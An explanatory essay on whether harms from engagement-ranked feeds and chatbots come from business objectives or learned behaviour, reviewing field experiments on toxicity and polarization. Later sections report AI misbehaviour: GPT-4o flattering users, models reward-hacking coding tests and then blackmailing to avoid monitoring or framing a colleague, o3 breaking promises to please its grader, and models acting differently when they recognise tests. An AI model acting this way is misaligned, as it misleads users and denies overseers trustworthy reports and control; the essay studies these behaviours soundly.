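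Other recent systems also use short-term rewards. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kuaishou shopping system that takes its reward from an existing ranking model. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that the shopping site Taobao updates its search suggestions every day with rewards based on clicks. Seven-day retention rose by 3.73% with the new system, but either better suggestions or changed tastes could have caused the rise.

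Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues likewise conclude in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) that OneRec's reinforcement learning matches its scoring model and does not optimize long-term reward. They built a music recommender that does optimize over a whole listening session, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, but tested it only on recorded data.

Pinterest has come closer to Russell's scenario. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that credits each recommended image with what the user does later in the same session, such as saving or downloading other images. The later the action, the less it counts, as with γ. An ordinary predictor can learn to estimate such rewards, so the system doesn't need reinforcement learning. Pinterest uses them in its home feed,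 search and notifications.

In the gardening example, a predictor trained on this kind of outcome would score the first feud video 1.2 and the gardening video 1.0. Scoring items separately therefore removes the incentive to change people only if the predicted outcome includes nothing that happens after the item.

Pinterest's tests found gains in engagement and retention. The published results don't show whether the images suited people better or changed them in ways that made them easier to keep engaged, since either would produce such gains. Training also credits a recommendation only for what happens in the same session, so it would give very little reward for a change in taste that took weeks to develop.

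### The missing measurement

There is better evidence that recommendations can change people than that recommenders learn to change them. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which a cue predicting whether participants would like a song changed how they rated it, especially when they trusted the system. On X, seven weeks of ranking shifted some users' political opinions. But neither result shows that a system learned to favor certain recommendations because of their effect on people.

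A platform could test this by training two versions of its recommender on the same data. Training would reward the first version only for a user's reaction to each item, and the second also for engagement over the following months. Researchers would randomly assign users to one version for several months, then show everyone the same feed and compare what the two groups chose. If users of the second version had moved further toward tastes that are easy to satisfy, that would be good evidence for Russell's claim. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they don't control the training.

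### Who is responsible for a strategy nobody wrote?

If a deployed system showed people feud videos because doing so changed their tastes, it would have learned that strategy during training rather than from an engineer. But people at the firm would have decided to reward it for clicks, including later ones. If they had rewarded only near-term clicks, the system would show gardening videos instead. It would also show gardening videos if it were rewarded for later clicks but never learned how feud videos change people's tastes. The harm requires both the firm's objective and the learned strategy, so it is entirely an interaction between them.

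The objective matters more than learned behavior when deciding how to repair the harm. A perfect optimizer of total clicks would also show the feud videos, so by that test the harm comes from the objective, and a better learner would make it more likely. Russell's argument is the strongest one for blaming learned behavior, but its remedy is still for the firm to change the reward or how far ahead the system optimizes.

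The simulation by Krueger and colleagues is a partial exception. If a firm wants only to predict each click accurately from the users it already has, a perfect optimizer would gain nothing by changing those users. In the simulation, the outer training loop lengthened the optimizer's horizon even though the stated goal stayed the same. People choose the training procedure too, but they may not realize that it has this effect, and adjusting the weights in the ranking formula would not remove it.

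## How much of the harm comes from users and from those who make the content?

A feed can show people insults only if somebody writes them, and ranking by engagement favors insults only if somebody responds to them. Dividing the harm into an objective part and a learned part holds both conditions fixed, because it compares different feeds for the same users and the same posts. Suppose a ranked feed shows 12 toxic posts per 100 and a chronological one shows 2, but the ranked feed would also show 2 if nobody replied to insults. The 10 extra posts would disappear if the company switched ranking off or if users stopped replying to insults. Users can therefore be a necessary cause of the harm without making the company's part any smaller. To find out how much users matter, researchers need to observe what they do when the feed stops favoring what they respond to.

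### Random posts for two million people

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports such a test on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which the paper calls TipTop. From February 2023, about 2 million users received random posts instead of personalized ones, while a control group of about 6 million kept the usual ranking. Users had agreed to experiments in the terms of service but did not know about this one. The main results cover the first month and 231,814 active users who viewed posts in Hindi. Google software scored each post for toxicity. Most of the toxic political posts attacked Muslims.

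| Measure over one month | Change with random posts |
|---|---|
| Time spent | −35% |
| Posts viewed | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post once seen | +18% |

Users in the control group saw about 19 toxic posts in the month, so the 27% drop amounts to roughly 5 posts. About half of the drop came from people viewing fewer posts of every kind. *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to lower use among people who were more interested in toxic posts. The totals for sharing and viewing imply that users' chance of sharing a toxic post they had seen rose by only 10% (0.80 / 0.73 = 1.10), so the 18% is presumably an average of individual users' rates.

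The effect of random posts depended on how toxic people's feeds had been before. Those whose feeds had been the most toxic saw 49% fewer toxic posts and shared 34% fewer. They also viewed 23% fewer posts overall and later reported spending more time on other apps. Those whose feeds had been the least toxic saw about 13 toxic posts instead of 10, but did not share more of them. TipTop's ranking had therefore been showing more toxic posts to people who responded to them than to people who did not.

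TipTop created the random feed by replacing its estimate of each user's tastes with random values close to the average user's, so the posts resembled what its system would recommend to a typical person, not an even draw from everything on the platform. The baseline therefore still contains some of what the system had learned. The design also changed after it was registered. Kalra (2023), in *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, planned to randomize 4 million users by neighborhood, but the paper describes 8 million users randomized individually. The two groups were similar before the experiment, so the change is no reason to doubt the main comparison.

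### What the elasticity assumes

To estimate how much the feed influences what people share, Kalra uses this model:

s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

Here s is the toxic proportion of the posts a user shares, q is the toxic proportion of the feed, and p is the toxic proportion the user would share based on taste alone. If θ is 0, what people see has no effect on the toxic proportion of what they share, and if θ is 1, that proportion matches the feed's. The estimate of θ is 0.16, so 1% less exposure to toxic posts cuts toxic sharing by 0.16%. Halving the toxic proportion of the feed would cut the toxic proportion of shares by only about 10%.

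The elasticity concerns only the mix of what people share, while the number of toxic shares also drops when people use the app less. This difference could explain why the elasticity seems to conflict with the experiment, in which toxic shares fell by 20% when toxic views fell by 27%.

Kalra assumes that tastes are fixed and that, before the experiment, TipTop showed each user exactly the proportion of toxic posts that suited them. The second assumption lets Kalra infer tastes from earlier behavior, but it also means that TipTop's system was already a perfect optimizer of use, so the learned part of the harm is zero by definition. If the predictors had overestimated some people's appetite for toxic posts, the model would count part of that error as the users' taste. The finding that people respond little to one month of different posts is solid, but the conclusion that their tastes caused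 the original exposure depends much more on the model.

### YouTube's recommendations and users' choices

On TipTop, people mostly view what the main feed offers. YouTube's users also search and subscribe, so researchers can study whether people choose more extreme videos than the system recommends. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using automated accounts and the browsing records of a large panel of US desktop users.

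They selected 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three only followed recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the third took a random video from the homepage.

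The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for centrists and largest for people who watched the most far-right content. Another test, with far-left viewers, gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' preferences mostly determine how partisan their viewing is, at least since YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019.

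This is good evidence that YouTube was not leading passive viewers toward extreme videos. It is weaker evidence about what people would watch without recommendations, because the real histories include videos that people found through recommendations. Suppose a third of the videos in a sidebar are far-right and one person always picks from that third. An account choosing at random would watch far-right videos only a third of the time and look moderate by comparison, even though every far-right video the person watched came from the sidebar.

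In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching a centrist viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Those few are a small learned error, since a perfect predictor would have stopped recommending far-right videos once the viewing changed. The test compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so the timing could differ for real users.

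### Hiding toxic posts changes what people write

A browser extension can reduce exposure to toxic posts while leaving the rest of the feed in place. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people in 2022, mostly through Twitter ads. For about half of them, the extension hid posts and comments that software rated as toxic. Over six weeks, it hid about 7% of what they would have seen on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and the average toxicity of the remaining text was 73% lower than in the control group.

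| Measure | Effect of hiding toxic text |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −9.2% |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −27% |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −6% |
| Time on 38 other websites | +22% |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments on Facebook | −30% |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments on Twitter | −25% |

The lower use suggests that toxic posts bring in engagement, so a perfect engagement optimizer would have a reason to show them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, which fits the idea that they engage with posts they would rather avoid. The effect on time is less certain than the table suggests, because an earlier draft by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2023) found no change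 in time spent on Facebook or Twitter.

In both versions, what people wrote was less toxic when they saw fewer toxic posts. This result is fairly close to Kalra's once the size of the change in exposure is taken into account, though the two look very different at first. With an elasticity of 0.16, cutting exposure by 73% would make what people share about 19% less toxic, compared with the 25% to 30% observed here. The remaining difference may arise because Kalra measured whether people passed on posts by others, while Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured what people wrote, which can include insults written in reply to insults they saw.

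If toxicity spreads in this way, experiments on individual users miss part of the effect of ranking. Suppose that people's posts become 0.25% less toxic for every 1% drop in their exposure to toxicity, and that a new ranking formula initially cuts everyone's exposure by 10%. People would then write less toxic posts, which would reduce exposure further, for a total reduction of about 13% (10 / 0.75). A test on a small group of users would measure only the initial 10%.

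Hiding toxic posts made users feel worse in a later experiment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in a study of 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and loneliness rose by 0.34. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers than from large accounts, which suggests that hiding toxic posts also removed some of their contact with others.

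This is one fairly small study, and Stray and colleagues found no significant change in well-being when their rankers moved toxic posts down instead of hiding them. But the study is a reason not to treat the number of toxic posts someone sees as a measure of harm to that person. The number may be a better measure of harm to the people the posts attack.

### When creators adapt

None of these experiments changed what creators stood to gain. In a hypothetical case, a creator's angry videos get 1,200 views each and calm ones get 1,000. Under a new ranking formula, angry videos would get 800 and calm ones would still get 1,000. If the platform tests the formula on 1% of users, the angry videos still get 1,196 views, so the creator keeps making them. Calm videos would get more views only if the new formula reached more than half of the audience.

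Political parties have said they adapted to a change Facebook made for everyone in 2018. According to internal documents reported by Stars and Stripes (2021), European politicians told a visiting Facebook team in 2019 that the new formula had changed politics "for the worse", and parties in Poland described a "social civil war" online. Parties in 12 European countries posted more negative content on Facebook in the 2019 European Parliament campaign than in the 2014 one. But much else in European politics changed over those five years, and politicians have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tone. The complaints are credible evidence of what parties believed Facebook rewarded, but weaker evidence of how much the formula changed what they posted.

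Creators also act on beliefs about ranking that may be wrong. *The Pin of Shame* (2025) reports interviews with creators who pin abusive comments to the top of their own comment sections, partly because they hope the controversy will bring them a larger audience. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) describes research in which some creators thought that algorithms favored provocative posts and changed their content to suit. If such a belief is false, the resulting harm comes from neither the formula nor the predictors, and changing the formula would not help unless creators noticed the change and believed it.

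Platforms influence what creators make through payment as well as attention. Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* describes people posting provocations to earn a share of X's advertising revenue, for which they need millions of views from verified users. X has begun to clamp down on the practice. In India, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Profiting from Hate Music* (2026) reports that major platforms and streaming services host and profit from songs that dehumanize Muslims and Christians. People at the firm set the payment rules, so these rules belong to the business objective even though they are not part of the ranking formula, and correcting the feed's weights and predictions would not by itself change them.

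Creators' responses also change what a perfect optimizer would do. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that uses viewers' attention to motivate creators. Such a platform can benefit from showing some viewers videos that aren't worth their time, because the extra attention encourages creators to make better videos for other viewers. An analyst who treated the supply of videos as fixed might mistake these recommendations for prediction errors.

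### A simulated network with no trained ranking model

Only a platform can test a new formula on everyone, including creators, so some researchers simulate the users instead. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) gave 500 simulated Americans personal profiles based on a national election survey. A language model decided what each of them posted and reposted, and whom they followed. Each timeline had ten posts, five from followed accounts and five from strangers.

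Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follows stayed within the user's own political group, a tenth of users had at least three-quarters of the followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization, because people repost what provokes them and use reposts to find new accounts to follow.

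The basic version of the simulation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it selected the strangers' posts by how often others had reposted them, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. This ranking has no trained predictor, so the result does suggest that the problems don't require learned behavior in the ranking system. The version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a better test of the engagement objective.

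| Measure | Strangers' posts chosen by reposts | Strangers' posts in chronological order |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the most popular account | 203 | 56 |
| Inequality of followers (0 = equal, 1 = one account has all) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Preference for following one's own side | Strong | About as strong |
| Link between partisanship and followers | Weak | Stronger |

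In this simulation, ranking by reposts caused much of the concentration of attention but not the political sorting, which came from whom the simulated users chose to follow. Removing the ranking even strengthened the advantage of partisan users. Showing users strangers' posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning reduced the partisan advantage and modestly reduced the sorting, but it left attention slightly more concentrated.

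These results depend on whether language models behave like people. A model told to play a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real Republican would, which would exaggerate the sorting. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested how well language models imitate X users in English and German, and argue that researchers should check simulations against real behavior in the setting being simulated. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) warns that simulations can inflate the size of effects.

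Reproducing known patterns is also a weak check on a simulation, because very different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that earlier simulations, including Larooij and Törnberg's, were validated this way. It instead compares the simulated effect of a change to the feed with the results of a field experiment on people. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point. Their simulation makes it plausible that users could produce political sorting without help from a ranking formula, but it can't show how much of the sorting on real platforms arose that way.

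### Tastes that earlier ranking may have shaped

User demand may be partly a result of ranking rather than a separate cause. The average user in Kalra's sample had joined TipTop in 2022, so the platform had been ranking posts for many of them for months before the experiment. People who shared more toxic posts tended to have joined earlier. Ranking may have given them a taste for such posts, or early users may have been different to begin with. Follow lists on X raise the same problem, because they still reflect the effects of ranking after people switch it off.

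A small monthly influence could become large if it accumulates. Suppose a platform halves the toxic proportion of someone's feed. With fixed tastes and an elasticity of 0.16, the toxic proportion of what they share falls by about 10% and stays there. If each month's sharing instead becomes the next month's taste, the fall reaches about 46% after a year. One month of data can't distinguish these cases. People with mild feeds did not start sharing more toxic posts, but they saw only about three extra toxic posts, so this result does little to distinguish them either.

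Some evidence suggests that tastes come from outside any one platform. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that found that people's consumption of radical videos on YouTube closely matched what they consumed elsewhere, and that closing the right-wing network Parler hardly reduced its users' consumption of conspiracy content. A single recommender is therefore unlikely to have created the demand, though several platforms, all ranking by engagement, could have created it together.

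TipTop's experiment could help settle the question because it continued until the end of 2023. If tastes are fixed, the toxic proportion of what people shared should have stopped falling soon after the first month. If tastes adapt, it should have kept falling among people whose feeds had been the most toxic. Kalra plans to analyze the later months. A stronger test would show new users random posts from the day they join, before the platform has ranked anything for them.

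## Does the same division hold for chatbots?

Outside researchers can't retrain the recommenders at TipTop or X, so the feed studies mostly had to infer what the predictors had learned. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are easier to experiment on because companies let anyone download some of them and train them further. A researcher can then keep the reward fixed while changing another part of the training.

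A chatbot's reward corresponds to the ranking formula in a feed. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals may measure whether an answer is correct, safe or well liked. People at the firm choose the signals and how much each one counts.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

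On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised whatever they wrote. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea had potential. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the chatbot's flattery to several changes made at once. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved the chatbot's memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

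Two harmless changes can combine to cause harm. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Change | Primary weight | Thumbs weight | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Add thumbs | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Weaken primary signal | 0.7 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
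| Both | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Training favors the flattering answer only in the last row, so engineers who tried each change separately would find nothing wrong.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company tried several candidates on some of its users, who preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it released HH because users had responded well to it.

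The weights on the reward signals were part of the business objective at the level of the formula, and the release was a decision at the level of launch tests. The flattery was learned, since OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it. But if users reward flattery, a model that perfectly optimized their thumbs ratings would flatter them too, so much of the fault lies in the objective. There may also have been a learning error, because a perfect optimizer would flatter only the users who respond well to it, and HH plainly flattered some who did not.

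OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures. Training the same model again without the thumbs signal would show how much the signal mattered. It may not have been the whole cause, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic and came out a month before the update that added the signal. OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have been worse at math, science and coding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, so OpenAI knowingly retained the behavior, as Meta did with its account recommendations.

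HH was in use for only a few days, which limits how much harm it could have done. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. But alarming emails from users had begun reaching the company in March, before HH existed. The count also has no comparison group, and among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis anyway. The cases are strong evidence that the chatbot responded badly to people in trouble, but they do not show how many of the crises it caused.

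### Cheating in training and misbehavior elsewhere

A laboratory experiment can separate reward from learning much more cleanly. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Their models learned reward hacking on coding tasks, passing the tests without solving the problems. According to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models then also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When instructions during training presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehavior did not follow.

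Jose and Stastny repeated this on Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Its instructions contained hints about both. In some runs, the researchers used a method called inoculation prompting, which meant adding a sentence to the instructions, such as one stating that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case".

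They then put the trained models in situations unrelated to coding tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, the model was a trading assistant that could gain a larger role by framing a human colleague for a legal violation. The researchers also used simulated conversations to test for deception and cooperation with misuse. Another language model judged the results, and the researchers averaged ten measures into one score, where higher is worse.

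| Training | Cheating on the coding tests | Misbehavior elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating pays, no permission | Nearly always by the end | 0.25 to 0.36, clearly worse than models that never learned to cheat |
| Cheating pays, instructions permit it | Continues | Very similar to models that never learned to cheat |
| Loopholes closed | None | Low |
| Documents approving of cheating, then training without permission | Nearly always by the end | 0.37 to 0.55 |

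The models in the first two rows started from the same model and trained on the same problems, with the same reward for the same tricks, so the reward cannot explain why they behaved so differently afterward. The difference must come from generalization, meaning what each model carried over from cheating to situations its training did not cover. In some runs without permission, the model never discovered the tricks, and its misbehavior did not rise either, so a reward that could be cheated was not enough by itself to increase misbehavior.

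The experiment also separates the two causes unusually clearly. Honest answers fail these tests, so a perfect optimizer would have to cheat, which means the cheating comes from the objective. Blackmail and framing a colleague come from learned behavior, since training did not reward either one.

Jose and Stastny think that models learn to link cheating with general bad conduct from the text they first train on. Permission to cheat in the instructions seems to stop that link from taking effect. The researchers tried to weaken the link by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. Afterward, the model spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, possibly because the documents had strengthened the link. Part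 of the gap existed before the cheating began, mostly in the blackmail scenario. A model's statements about a behavior are evidently a poor guide to what it will learn from practicing it.

Whether permission changed the objective as well as the learning depends on what "objective" means. The scoring rule stayed the same, but permission brought the developers' request into line with it, so a model that cheated was no longer disobeying anyone. The experiment therefore isolates generalization only if the objective is the scoring rule, which is the usual meaning in this kind of training. The same ambiguity arose with feeds, where a formula can conflict with the company's own goal.

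The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of problems, with five training runs for each condition without the documents and four for each condition with them. They note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from permission in another replication. There is now fairly good evidence that cheating can spread into other misconduct, but it is not well established how reliably a sentence of permission prevents this.

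### Models that follow the grader

Cheating is visible in a program's code, but a model can also do the right thing only because it expects a reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's answers. The definition leaves open whether the model values the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

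A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The difference in behavior between the copies measures how far the model follows the grader's preferences over the leadership's. The researchers used documents instead of the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may treat such a statement as false or as a sign of a test.

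Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
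|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 9% is the striking figure. That version could keep a promise, and mostly did when the documents said that honesty was advantageous.

The researchers found the same trend, on average, across 14 coding tests in which the conflict concerned harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The size of the trend varied from test to test. The models' tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to any authority.

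The method also passed a check on models whose training the researchers knew. A summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes two models that another group had trained to cheat. The gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and changed far less for the other, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

The result may not hold for every model. In December, the blogger vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* finding no such effect when applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this does not refute the finding about o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. The o3 versions were also not the product OpenAI released.

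Whether reward-seeking is a fault in the objective or in the learned behavior depends on which objective is the standard. A perfect optimizer of the grader's score would break the promise whenever that scored better. If the standard is the score, the fault lies in the objective, and more training makes it worse. If the standard is what OpenAI's leadership wants, the model has learned the wrong goal, as in goal misgeneralization. A developer could fix the first problem with a grader that punishes broken promises, but the model might then keep its promises only where it expects a grader to check.

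### Why such behavior spreads

Why would training produce a model that sides with its grader when nobody at OpenAI asked for one? Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, treats this as a question about selection and introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

The idea resembles natural selection, in which a trait spreads if its carriers leave more offspring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, also borrows from population genetics. It reports that a behavior's initial frequency and its advantage under the reward together predict how it changes during reinforcement learning. A related equation, fitted to a single training run, predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of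 0.79.

In the simplest model of selection, the odds of a behavior grow exponentially:

odds after t rounds = starting odds × e^(s × t)

Here s is the behavior's average advantage in reward, and e is about 2.718. Two invented strategies can serve as an example over 30 rounds of training. One is a trick that defeats a particular kind of test, and the other is working out what the grader will check.

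| Strategy | Share of answers at the start | Extra reward where it works | Tasks where it works | Average advantage | Share after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick for one kind of test | 10% | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 0.05 | 33% |
| Working out what the grader checks | 1% | 0.2 | All | 0.20 | 80% |

The second strategy starts out rarer and gains less each time, but it works everywhere, so more varied training should favor it. *Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis based on a toy model in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. The invented example assumes that the advantage stays constant as the strategy spreads, but in practice the advantage shrinks. Jose and Stastny point out that once the model cheats on every attempt at a problem, all the attempts earn the same reward and the model stops changing.

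The two ingredients correspond roughly to the two causes that this division tries to separate. The reward determines the advantage, and earlier training determines how common the behavior is at the start. Growth needs both, so the result can't be divided into separate shares for each, which is Lewontin's objection again. Selection can explain why cheating spread among Jose and Stastny's models, but it doesn't fully explain why blackmail rose too, since blackmail earned no reward and so had no advantage of its own. It rose with the cheating because the model had already linked the two.

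### Where the comparison with feeds fails

A feed applies its formula every time somebody opens the app, whereas a chatbot's reward normally operates only during training. X can change the weight on replies and reorder everyone's posts the same day, but OpenAI could not undo the flattery by turning down the thumbs signal, because the model had already learned from it. The company first changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and then restored the older model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promises further changes to both training and system prompts. A feed's predictor has no equivalent of a system prompt, since it cannot follow instructions.

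This also makes the perfect optimizer harder to define. A ranking formula scores any post for any user, so it determines what a perfect optimizer would show, even if that is hard to find. But a reward for passing coding tests does not score an email that blackmails an executive. Outside the situations the reward covers, the objective part has no definite value, and the model's behavior depends on how it generalizes.

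Chatbots also lack an obvious baseline for measuring harm. A ranked feed can be compared with the same posts in chronological order, but a chatbot can't produce replies without its model. Researchers could compare it with an earlier version, the same model before reinforcement learning, or a search engine, and each comparison would give a different amount of harm. For example, HH would look less harmful compared with GG, which also flattered people, than with a model that didn't.

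A feed mostly selects what other people have written, so the supply of posts limits the harm it can do, and the writers share the responsibility. A chatbot writes its own answers, so no creator chose to post the flattering reply about the cereal cafe. Users still influence the answers through what they ask and which answers they reward, and the links that Jose and Stastny describe come from text people wrote.

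Chatbots that work as agents, using tools to carry out a task, also act over many steps. If one recommendation in 100 is bad, a user who sees 100 posts sees about one bad post. If an agent has a 1% chance of taking a harmful shortcut at each step, and the steps are independent, about 63% of its 100-step tasks will include at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63). Later steps may build on the shortcut or conceal it, so even a low error rate per step can spoil a large share of tasks.

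Finally, a feed's predictor gives the same estimates whether or not an engineer is checking them, so a calibration test can reveal its errors. A language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that sided with the user over the grader because they recognized the choice as a test. A reward-seeking model could pass many such tests, and its good scores would be weak evidence of how it behaves when nothing is grading it.

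## Where should interventions be aimed?

The experiments on feeds and chatbots point to several causes of harm, and fixing one can leave the others in place. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) sort possible fixes by whose goals a system fails to serve. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, even at other people's expense. It has social alignment if it pursues society's goals, counting everyone it affects. The two differ in how they treat externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated.

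Two of Korinek and Balwit's examples concern Mark, who builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network and then learns that it increases political polarization. In the first, Mark is dismayed, and they treat the harm as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. In the second, he does not change course, and they treat the same harm from the same software as a failure of social alignment.

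Direct alignment can fail because the operator chose the wrong goal, conveyed it badly or built a system that carries it out wrongly. Failures of direct alignment therefore include both prediction errors and formulas that don't serve the company. In the earlier invented example, the deployed feed showed 10 more toxic posts per 100 than the chronological one.

| Source of the extra toxic posts | Posts per 100 | Type of failure |
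|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors | 3 | Direct |
| A formula that serves the company's goal badly | 5 | Direct |
| The company's goal | 2 | Social |

The company has its own reasons to remove the first 8, but somebody else will probably have to make it remove the last 2.

Social alignment requires a view of what society wants, and people disagree about that. Korinek and Balwit suggest holding systems only to preferences that nearly everyone shares. Nearly everyone agrees that Instagram should not suggest children's accounts to predatory adults, but people disagree about how many angry political posts a feed should show, so a regulator who set a number would be taking a side. Korinek and Balwit add that the best amount of an externality is not always zero, because a system's benefits may outweigh its harm to others.

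Korinek had already applied the distinction to Facebook in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, and judged most of the problems in the company's leaked documents to be social. Mark Zuckerberg's 2021 campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccines was an exception, because the company could not get its platform to do what its chief executive wanted, and Facebook became a major source of misinformation about the vaccines.

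### Should outsiders work on this at all?

Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, argued that making recommenders serve users' considered wishes was one of the best projects for altruists with technical skills. Their main reason was that the work would also help align far more capable AI. Both tasks require software that learns what people want from limited feedback and withstands attempts to manipulate it. Work on recommenders also gets quick results from billions of users.

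They also estimated the direct benefit. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is a guess, and Vendrov said he had very low confidence in the numbers.

Rohin Shah, who led the paper on goal misgeneralization, objected that the evidence of harm was weak. Shah argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody can be confident that a change will do more good than harm. A recommender trained on people's considered judgments might take away mindless fun that some of them want. Shah also saw no reason to expect altruists to do better than a platform's own staff, except where the company's incentives diverge from what is good.

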